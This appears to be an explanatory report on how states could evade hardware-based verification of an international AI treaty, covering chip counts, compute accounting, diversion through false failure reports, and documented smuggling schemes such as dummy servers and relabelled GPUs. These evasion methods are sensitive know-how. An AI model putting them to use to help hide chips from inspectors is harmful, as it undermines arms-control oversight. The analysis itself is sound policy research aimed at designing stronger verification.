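# How a state could cheat on hardware-based verification of an AI agreement

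## What hardware verification checks and what a cheating state must get past

Hardware-based verification of an AI agreement means monitoring the chips that AI runs on to check whether a state is keeping its promises. Two governments might agree to train no model above a certain size, or to release powerful models only after testing how much they help weapon makers. Each would want to check the other's compliance rather than trust its assurances. Researchers call the state being checked the prover and the party checking it the verifier. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both. No such treaty exists, but several groups have worked out what one might contain.

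### Why watch chips

Developers make AI models out of data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. A state can copy data and algorithms onto a drive without any outsider noticing, but compute requires physical hardware. To train a large model, or set its numerical weights, developers use thousands of accelerators at a time. These are chips for AI work, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for keeping the United States ahead of China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI.

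The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives five reasons for checking compute rather than something else: frontier AI requires it, large amounts of it are visible, its owner can deny it to others, inspectors can count it, and few firms control its supply. The Board estimates that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity and cooling. Nvidia rates its H100 accelerator at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

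Smaller data centers are therefore easier to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that a data center with more than 100,000 H100s' worth of chips is hard to conceal and that intelligence services can probably find one with around 10,000. They say it is unclear whether one with 1,000 could be found, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These estimates have not been tested against a state trying to hide a data center, and they come from people who want such a treaty.

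Ordinary computers could in principle do the same arithmetic as AI accelerators, but so far nobody has come close to training a frontier model on them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay defending chip rules, the largest successful decentralized training run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used accelerators, though in scattered locations.

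This reasoning has a serious weakness, however, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a verifier who must watch clusters of 1,000 chips today will have to watch clusters of about 330 next year and 110 the year after to stop the same models. Their remedy is to restrict research on algorithms too, which is a much larger demand on a state than counting its chips and probably harder to check.

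How much training a stock of chips allows follows from one formula:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × time

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice; it loses the rest waiting for data from memory and other chips. Because accelerators differ, analysts convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, which is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

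Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s training with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization. Each chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice its 16-bit rate, so together they perform 16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 16-bit numbers, both times double. With 1,000 chips using 8-bit numbers, reaching 10²⁴ takes about twelve days instead of two years, which is why much of the debate about cheating concerns how many chips a state can obtain.

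### What a state might promise

The figures in that example come from a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, written by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. States would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared facility open to monitoring. The definition also covers clusters with large memory or fast links between machines. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would exceed that limit by accident. A state would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate its clusters. This first count would be its baseline declaration, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. Training above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek used for V3, would be illegal.

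Someone with 16 unregistered chips can, in a week, do enough training to require approval, but would have to run them for two years to reach the forbidden amount. To break the rule, a state therefore has to keep a larger cluster off the register, make several small clusters work as one, or train past the limit inside a facility that inspectors visit.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, in which Washington and Beijing act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, a July 2026 news summary, the two countries would track 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites". The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes it will take about ten years for compute that nobody can track to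 become feasible.

Taken at face value, 98.5% leaves 1.5% outside. In a stock of 10 million H100e, for example, that is 150,000. If a state could make them all work together under the assumptions of the MIRI example, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their proportion. The Plan A team has modeled what a covert project might hold back, but its members report in *Additional research for Plan A* that their intuitions differed and that they remain substantially uncertain.

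A state could also agree to use a data center only for inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs, and not for training new models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how wiring could enforce this. An inspector might allow 128 chips fast connections among themselves but only a very slow one to the outside. Inference would still work because a word of output is only a few bytes. Training across several groups of chips would be very slow because the chips must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but not to the prover's code, which should make the arrangement easier for a secretive owner to accept. To cheat, a state would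 need a way to train within one group of chips or through the slow connection, or a second connection that the inspectors miss.

### Two questions for the verifier

Whichever promise a state makes, the verifier has to find out whether the state's declared chips do what it claims and whether it has chips it never declared. The two groups are usually called declared compute and covert compute. But a state can also cheat at a site that inspectors visit every week. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organization RAND, divides the categories slightly differently, counting unexplained activity in a known data center as undeclared use, alongside hidden sites.

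To verify declared compute, inspectors first count the chips on site, compare their serial numbers with the register and install cameras to detect any removals. A more technical method is attestation, in which a chip signs a cryptographic report on its identity, software, location or work. For instance, a chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers at known places, though anyone who extracts its secret key can forge the answer.

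Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they compute. To check that, Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the prover keeps a register of every job and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The prover then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Even a small unconfirmed share can leave room for a large run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for each month. If the verifier confirms 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are under 3% of the total, but at the speed in the MIRI example they still yield about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, most of the way to the draft treaty's ceiling.

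Two techniques help the verifier confirm the entries. A network tap copies the data that pass between chips, so an analyst can compare the traffic with the declared job. To protect trade secrets, the tap can give the verifier only a digital fingerprint of each stretch of data, which commits the prover to that record without disclosing it. The verifier can also rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on a separate cluster, where the same model with the same input should produce the output the prover declared. Both sides must trust this cluster, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve.

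Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know exists, so finding covert compute requires other tools. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists those that a government can use without the suspect's permission: satellite images in visible and infrared light, power consumption, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It also gives a way to evade each one. A state might build underground and release the heat into a large body of water, put the data center inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, use older or domestic chips, and keep the staff small. Each of these makes the covert project more expensive, slower or smaller, and doing all of them together hampers it more.

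Partly for that reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Few factories can make advanced accelerators, so a verifier who knows their output can compare it with the declared stock to look for missing chips. Searching for buildings becomes less useful if developers learn to spread one training run across many of them. Tracking chips fails if the initial count is wrong, and it misses factories the verifier doesn't know about.

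Baker and colleagues group the methods for answering both questions into six layers. They think any one layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What the verifier gains | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of the chip's activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers, older chips that may need replacing |
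| Network taps | Traffic between chips to set against the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, together with partial re-runs of declared work | Needs trusted clusters for the analysis and sensors in the data centers |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
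| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties can hardly check it, and its reach is unclear |

The layers of verification are independent, so a state that forged its chip reports would still have to keep its engineers from talking and disguise its power use. But Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely on people, such as engineers willing to report cheating. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a smaller program could escape the checks they describe.

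Experts disagree about how soon the technical layers could be ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That rating assumes that algorithms improve fast and that training over scattered sites loses little efficiency, both of which would make cheating easier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Much of this disagreement may be about access to data centers. Scher and Thiergart hold that physical inspection can often replace technology that does not exist yet. If they are right, the date depends largely on how many foreign inspectors a government will tolerate in its data centers.

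### Sneaking out and breaking out

A state can break its commitments secretly or openly. In a sneak-out, it hides the training of a forbidden model while still filing declarations and receiving inspectors. In a breakout, it no longer pretends to comply and races to finish before anyone can stop it. Verification defends against a sneak-out but can only give warning of a breakout. The outcome of a breakout then depends on how many chips the state already has and how fast others react.

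Scher and colleagues accept that keeping existing chips could make breakout quick. If states scrapped the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal still keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and concentrates them in known places partly so that other states can disable them in an emergency. Chips that a state hides during a sneak-out could also be used in a later breakout.

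The need for secrecy puts the sneaking state at a disadvantage. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied an opponent who is willing to cheat but not to be caught cheating. For a treaty, the idea comes to this: a state stays honest when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a government thinks exposure would hurt it ten times as much as a secret project would help it, a verifier can deter the government with only slightly more than a 10% chance of catching it. No single check has to be very good. If each monthly check has an independent 5% chance of exposing the project, the chance of exposure over two years is 71%.

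Real conditions are less favorable to the verifier. The checks may not be independent, because a state can rehearse on copies of the equipment, and a trick that fools a sensor once will probably fool it again. A mismatched record may be an innocent fault, and the prover will insist that it is, so a detection matters only if other governments believe it and act on it. The most serious problem is the gain from cheating, because a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle its rivalries for good could value it so highly that no penalty would outweigh it. The verifier would then have to discover the project early enough for others to stop it, since the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it.

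Nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI treaty, and no such treaty is close to being signed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still write that the political will does not exist in the conference version of the MIRI proposal. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Brookings found the two countries moving apart on AI governance in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

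The evidence on cheating therefore comes from related subjects. US export controls have produced a record of chip smuggling, but under a treaty smugglers would also face inspectors and might have a government's help. Governments have hidden entire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs from inspectors, but the materials involved behave very differently from chips. Experiments test individual parts of the problem, such as how well training works over slow connections. Models combine these parts, but changing one assumption, such as the size of the undeclared chip stock, can greatly change their results.

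## Holding back or diverting chips from the declared stock

A state that wants covert compute can start by diverting chips it already owns. It bought them legally or made them at home, so it needs no smugglers or secret factory and only has to keep some of them away from inspectors. It can set chips aside while a deal is still being negotiated, leave them out of its baseline declaration, or remove them from a declared data center years later and report them as broken. The number of chips it can divert depends heavily on the size of its stock.

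### How many chips China could draw on

By the end of 2025, smugglers had allegedly diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) to China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that this is about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of roughly 1.2 million H100e. Its median estimate for all smuggled chips, reported or not, is 660,000 H100e, which would bring the total to about 1.9 million. About 220,000 H100e of the legal imports were H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within earlier US export limits.

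US policy could have greatly enlarged this stock in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications for the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved 879,868 chips for Chinese firms, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). An H200 has better memory than an H100 but performs the same number of operations per second, and AMD's chip is rated somewhat faster. The licenses therefore cover about 880,000 H100e or a little more, enough to increase the legal and domestic stock by nearly three-quarters.

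However, the government's tables, dated May 11, list these chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping them. The chips licensed in those six months therefore probably add little to what China holds.

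A verifier who can't tell whether China received 880,000 chips or almost none has a serious problem on the first day of an agreement. If Beijing declared that hardly any H200s had arrived, Washington would have to check the claim against Nvidia's and AMD's shipping records. The published licenses wouldn't be enough, because chips might have shipped later under amended licenses or through other countries. Licensed chips would at least be among the better documented ones in China. The seller, buyer and quantity are on file, and every product has to go through independent testing in the United States, where someone could record serial numbers. Most of the records for Chinese-made chips are in China.

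The United States would have far more chips to hide than China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that in 2027 the compute installed in the United States will be seven times what Chinese firms can use if Washington keeps making deals over its export controls, and twelve times if it enforces them strictly. A treaty that tolerated a 1% counting error on both sides would let Washington hide seven to twelve times as much compute as Beijing. Beijing would have good reason to ask for a limit on the number of missing chips instead of a percentage.

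### Hoarding before a deal

A state that expects to sign an agreement can start hiding chips during the months or years of negotiation. It might spread purchases among small companies, resell chips until they are hard to trace, or put them in military buildings. No agreement yet prohibits this, and no inspectors are there to see it.

The last year before a deal matters most because the stock of chips grows so fast. Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100e are about 3% of the world's stock, which puts the total at about 22 million at the end of 2025. The Plan A scenario assumes around 200 million at the start of 2029. The stock would have to more than double every year to reach that level, so over half of all chips would be less than a year old if a deal took effect then. A state could build up a large reserve from new chips without touching any already running in a known data center.

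Hoarding chips costs little by a government's standards. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, storing 60,000 of them ties up about $1.9 billion. The state also loses the computing those chips would have done, unless it runs them in small data centers.

To counter hoarding, an agreement could require chipmakers, cloud companies and resellers to hand over sales records for several years before the signing, and a government could start collecting its own companies' records long before it has a treaty. Negotiators could also shorten the interval between announcing a deal and freezing the movement of chips. A state that began hoarding early enough would still have most of the chips it wanted, but it would have to account for purchases it made when it had less reason to hide them.

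### The first count

However a state acquired its chips, the baseline declaration is where it must either list them or lie. Small percentages turn into large clusters here:

| Stock | 0.1% missing | 1% missing | 5% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, legal and domestic, end of 2025 (1.2 million H100e) | 1,200 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| China with smuggled chips, end of 2025 (1.9 million) | 1,900 | 19,000 | 95,000 |
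| World, end of 2025 (22 million) | 22,000 | 220,000 | 1.1 million |
| World, start of 2029 in the Plan A scenario (200 million) | 200,000 | 2 million | 10 million |

A 99% correct count of China's legal and domestic stock would leave 12,000 H100e unaccounted for. At the speed in the MIRI example, those chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably find a single data center of that size, but that a state could split the chips among a dozen smaller ones that might escape notice.

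Inspectors can shrink the error by checking serial numbers, but a lot depends on whose list they use. If they pick chips from the state's own declaration and go to look at them, they find out whether the declared chips exist. They learn nothing about chips that the state left out. For those they need a list that the state did not write, such as the manufacturers' production and sales records, and they have to ask the state to produce chips picked at random from it. The chance of finding at least one gap is

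chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of chips on the outside list that the state can't produce and n is the number of chips that inspectors ask for. If 1% are missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding a gap. If 0.1% are missing, inspectors need 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, n has to be about 3/f, however big the stock is.

Limiting the absolute number of hidden chips, however, takes more checks as the stock grows. To be 95% sure of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing, inspectors need about 3,600 checks in a stock of 1.2 million and 66,000 in a stock of 22 million. An international agency with access to the sites could manage even 66,000 checks.

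This is harder in practice because honest owners lose chips too. Suppose a careful company can't account for 2% of its chips because of record-keeping errors, and a cheating state is missing 2.5%. A single missing chip then doesn't prove cheating, so inspectors have to show that the rate is too high. With a 5% risk of a false accusation and a 95% chance of catching the cheat, that takes about 9,500 checks instead of 600. Everyone also has to agree that the honest rate is 2%, which inspectors can't establish by sampling the suspect's own data centers, however many chips they check.

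The outside list is also incomplete, and a state will hide the chips that are missing from it. On Epoch's median estimate, about a third of China's compute is smuggled, so the sellers' records don't show who really owns it. Beijing might also be reluctant to declare those chips because doing so would expose the suppliers. An amnesty for smuggled chips declared at the start could make the count more accurate, although it would reward the people who broke US law.

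The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, gives some idea of how such a count might go, though no treaty was involved. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment across Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000, about 111,000 H100e, as possibly diverted to China, but its model allows that none were. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that US authorities have investigated the company for more than two years. Nvidia knew what it had sold and could visit the sites, but it still could not show where the rest had gone. Treaty inspectors would have more legal power than Nvidia, but a cheating government could obstruct them in ways that a private company can't.

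### Finding the chips that already exist

MIRI's draft treaty leaves the initial search for chips to the states themselves, so a dishonest government could deliberately search badly. The 120-day deadline for moving clusters into declared facilities would also make it easier to divert chips, because thousands would be in transit at once and a truck bound for a hidden site would look like any other. To prevent this, inspectors could record and seal chips before they leave their original location, but they would need to be in the country from the first day and know where the chips are.

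Scher and Thiergart compare physical inspection with location reports from the chips themselves as ways of checking where chips are. Inspection could start immediately, but a state could cheat by moving chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, who would then count them twice. Visiting sites on the same day, or sealing each chip after counting it, prevents this. Inspectors also have to check each chip's identity, since a state could put the serial number of a new chip on an old or broken one.

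Location reports from the chips would spare states most of the visits. Reuters reports that Nvidia has built software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. Nvidia offers it to customers as an option but opposes a bill that would make location checks mandatory. Knowing the country helps enforce export controls, which aim to keep chips out of China, but verifying an agreement with China would require knowing the building. If a chip proves its location by how fast it replies to a signal, the delay gives only a maximum distance. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a one-millisecond round trip could be up to 100 kilometers away. A hidden data center on the other side of Shanghai would pass the same test as the declared one.

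Precise measurements from a server inside the declared building would narrow down a chip's location, but someone would have to protect that server, which would again require inspectors. The method also works only if the chip is switched on and connected. A chip that never responds may be broken, in storage or running a secret project, and older chips may lack the necessary features.

Both methods confirm the locations of known chips, so neither can find a chip that nobody has listed. They therefore work best in combination with sales records, and worst for chips from the prover's own factories.

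### Removing chips after the count

A state that declared all its chips honestly may later decide to cheat, and would then have to get chips out of monitored buildings. *Article VII* (If Anyone Builds It), the chip-use article of MIRI's draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site verification and suggests inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Power readings would be of little use against small removals, because taking 1,000 chips out of a hall with 100,000 lowers its power draw by about 1%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily mask. Cameras and serial-number checks are more useful for detecting removals of that size.

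Suppose a state takes 1,000 chips a month out of a stock of 1.2 million and leaves them on the register. Inspectors who check 300 random entries every month have a 22% chance of finding a missing chip in the first month and a 92% chance of finding at least one by the fourth, when 4,000 chips are gone. Removing chips slowly doesn't help much, because the missing chips accumulate. A state therefore needs a reason to take the chips off the register.

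The most convenient excuse for removing chips from the declared stock is that they have failed. Accelerators fail at rates that vary with age, heat and workload. If 5% of a stock of 1.2 million chips fail in a year and the state reports 6%, it frees 12,000 working chips. A server usually holds eight accelerators, so a state could also write off all eight when one fails. Inspectors can stop this by counting chips rather than servers and refusing to remove any chip from the count until they have seen it. They would test each chip reported as failed, match it against the photographs or cryptographic identity recorded in the first count, and watch it being destroyed.

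With that rule in place, the state needs a broken chip to hand over for every working one it keeps. A covert project would have some, because its own chips fail too. If the state could give a dead chip the identity of a live one, it could replace the covert project's failed chips with working ones from the declared stock. It would have to defeat the identity check thousands of times, and a single bad forgery could expose the scheme.

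Retirement offers a larger opportunity to divert chips, because companies replace whole generations when newer ones use less electricity for the same work. A state could claim to have shredded tens of thousands of old chips at once while keeping them, and though slower, they would still work. Here too, inspectors would need to witness the destruction, because a recycling company's certificate would come from a firm under the control of the state being checked.

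A state could explain a chip's temporary absence by saying it is being repaired or moved. If 0.5% of 1.2 million chips are always overdue from repair, 6,000 chips are outside monitoring at any time, even though each one eventually comes back. Verifiers could set a time limit on repairs, after which a chip counts as missing, or station inspectors at the few shops allowed to do them. For transfers between declared sites, it should be enough to seal the container, record its departure and arrival, and check that the chips that arrive are the ones that left.

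### What the Plan A team expects

Plan A estimates that if China started a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so it leaves about a one in ten chance that China could get more. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China's effort is also competent. These figures come from the LessWrong discussion of the plan, where a reader quoted its supplement on covert projects and gave the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

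With 200 million H100e in the world, the estimate ranges from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million (0.75%). According to Epoch, China held about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If its share were the same when the deal began, the median would be about a twelfth of China's chips, and the upper end almost a sixth. Inspectors with a complete list of Chinese chips could detect that large a shortfall with a few dozen random checks. The estimate is therefore plausible only if many chips are missing from any reliable list, or if the "acquired" chips include many that China smuggled or made in secret.

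Members of the team said in the discussion that the median of 1.5 million H100e does not account for the chance that the United States finds the project later. They consider later detection very likely for a project that large, though they are less sure of it than of detection by 2040, when they expect better tools such as reliable lie detectors. They added that in the branch of their scenario where a covert project goes ahead, it has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median. Nobody outside the team has published a check of these numbers, and the team's members disagreed among themselves, so the interval is best read as an informed guess.

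How worrying these numbers are depends partly on the rest of the plan. The AI Futures Project wants progress to come mainly from adding compute while governments hold back new algorithms, because it thinks ideas leak to covert projects but chips don't. Under that policy the declared stock keeps growing, so a fixed number of diverted chips becomes a smaller share of the total. If the world's stock grew tenfold, 1.5 million H100e would fall from 0.75% of it to 0.075%. That is reassuring if the danger is a covert project catching up with the legal ones, but it doesn't address Scher and colleagues' concern about the absolute number of diverted chips.

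### Yield, time and signatures

The table applies the methods to a stock of 1.2 million H100e. The cheating rates are illustrative, since no one has measured them.

| Method | Possible yield | Time needed | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding before a deal | 60,000, if the stock doubles in a year and the state hides 5% of the new chips | Up to a year, before inspections begin | Deliveries with no data center to match, buyers that close soon afterwards |
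| Omission from the first count | 12,000 for each 1% left out | None after the declaration | Serial numbers in sellers' records that the state can't produce |
| False failures | 12,000 a year for each extra percentage point | Years | Higher failure rates than at comparable sites, "dead" chips that work |
| Overdue repairs | 6,000, if 0.5% are always away | Weeks, but the state has to rotate the chips | Repairs that take too long, chips that never reach the shop |

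A state that wanted 100,000 H100e would need more than eight years to get them by falsely reporting chip failures at this rate, but it could have them on the first day by leaving 8% of its stock out of the declaration. A government planning a large covert project therefore has a strong incentive to cheat at the beginning, and verifiers should spend most of their effort checking the initial declaration.

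A state could move the hardware quickly. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, with 72 accelerators, weighs about 1.8 metric tons and provides roughly 180 H100e. At that ratio, 100,000 H100e would weigh about 1,000 metric tons, or 50 truckloads. Preparing buildings with enough electricity and cooling would take much longer and would also leave traces.

Hidden chips also wear out. If a tenth of them fail every year and the state can't replace them, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would shrink to fewer than 900,000 in five years. Each attempt to replace them from the declared stock gives inspectors another chance to notice. A request for spare parts or technical help for a chip that the register lists as destroyed would be especially hard to explain, and the engineers who install the chips would know that the equipment was undeclared.

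A mismatch in the records can show that chips are missing long before anyone knows where they are. The state will blame clerical errors, and after the first inquiry it will know which chips the inspectors are looking for. Megaspeed's missing GPUs led to years of investigation before the US put the company on a trade blacklist. A covert project running the chips would have used that time to train its model, so an agreement would need to specify in advance the largest acceptable gap and how many days a state has to produce the chips.

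## Smuggling chips and renting them abroad

A state that can't take enough chips from its own stock could secretly buy more or rent them in another country. Chinese companies have done both since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. They were evading American law rather than a treaty, and most of the cases have not yet gone to trial, but prosecutors and reporters have described these schemes in more detail than anyone has described other ways of obtaining covert compute.

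### How smugglers move chips

Large smuggling schemes usually run through a company in a country whose firms may buy the chips freely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two versions. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud provider that buys large numbers directly from server makers and passes on only some of them. The cloud provider should be harder to catch because it has customers and a working data center to show visitors.

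The largest prosecution concerns a company of this kind. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers and pose as the end user. Super Micro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes for China. Bloomberg's sources identify the firm as OBON, of Bangkok, and name Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denies doing any business with OBON or the brokers and says its data centers have never used banned Nvidia chips.

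Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of American-assembled servers reached China from late April to mid-May 2025 alone. They also allege that most of what Company-1 ordered went to China, because it had no room to store or use so much equipment, so Epoch AI assumes that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Epoch converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, $510 million comes to about 29,000 H100e, which would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours at the speed in the MIRI example.

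Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious, and as the orders increased they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly worked to lift the holds, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and produced false leases for data-center space. They also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras filmed them.

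A replica server with a genuine serial number still can't compute, so an inspector can expose it by switching it on. If 80% of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who switches on three at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one dummy. Replicas therefore work best against inspectors who only count boxes and read labels. A careful cheat would keep more real servers in the building, which would leave fewer to divert.

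The scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, about two and a half years before prosecutors made it public. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and the Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

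Operation Gatekeeper broke up a smaller network that bought its chips inside the United States. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston businessman and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million by wire from China. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that straw buyers told sellers the chips were for American customers or for countries where exports needed no license, and that warehouse workers then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan.

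Perhaps a quarter of these chips reached China. The Wire China found in the court documents that Hao Global ordered 2,400 GPUs from Lenovo for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each. At that price, $160 million would buy nearly 7,000 GPUs, but Epoch counts only 1,776 as having arrived, based on the plea deal. Federal agents detained some of the equipment, and one defendant allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, a year after the shipments began.

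Smugglers can ship baseboards, the circuit boards that each hold eight GPUs, instead of whole servers, and a buyer can fit them into other machines. Hao Global's order was for 300 baseboards. A front company could also install real servers, pass an inspection, then dismantle them and send the boards on. A single inspection at delivery does little to prevent this. Epoch recounts that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site for a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, yet it lists all the chips as smuggled. To catch dismantling, inspectors would have to return without notice and check the boards as well as the cabinets.

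### A cloud company and the public record

Bloomberg revealed that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer GPUs at its sites than it had imported. If the allegations against it are true, Megaspeed fits the second version in the CNAS report. The company denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Washington blacklisted the company only in November 2026, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports. During those 17 months, the company could still look for other suppliers.

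C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, found that Megaspeed has a network of owners who may have ties to China. It also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes how buyers hide a few GPUs in a large contract for many products, often through resellers with no license from Nvidia.

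C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow of smuggled chips. The 50 shipments are worth about 0.5% of what Company-1 bought, and several went through the same region in the same years. An analyst with only trade data would have caught the small smugglers but missed the largest, whose records listed a legitimate buyer.

### Estimating the total

Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. Epoch combined two separate estimates to get these numbers.

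The first estimate starts from chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press reports add up to about 282,000 H100e, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of that. Epoch discounts the allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and then scales up for smuggling that nobody noticed. A rough version of the calculation goes like this:

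- Suppose three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. With the smaller cases, that makes about 191,000 H100e.
- Epoch's median assumption is that 80% of reporting is accurate, which leaves about 153,000.
- Its median assumption is that the public learns of 25% of smuggling, so the total is 153,000 / 0.25, or about 610,000.

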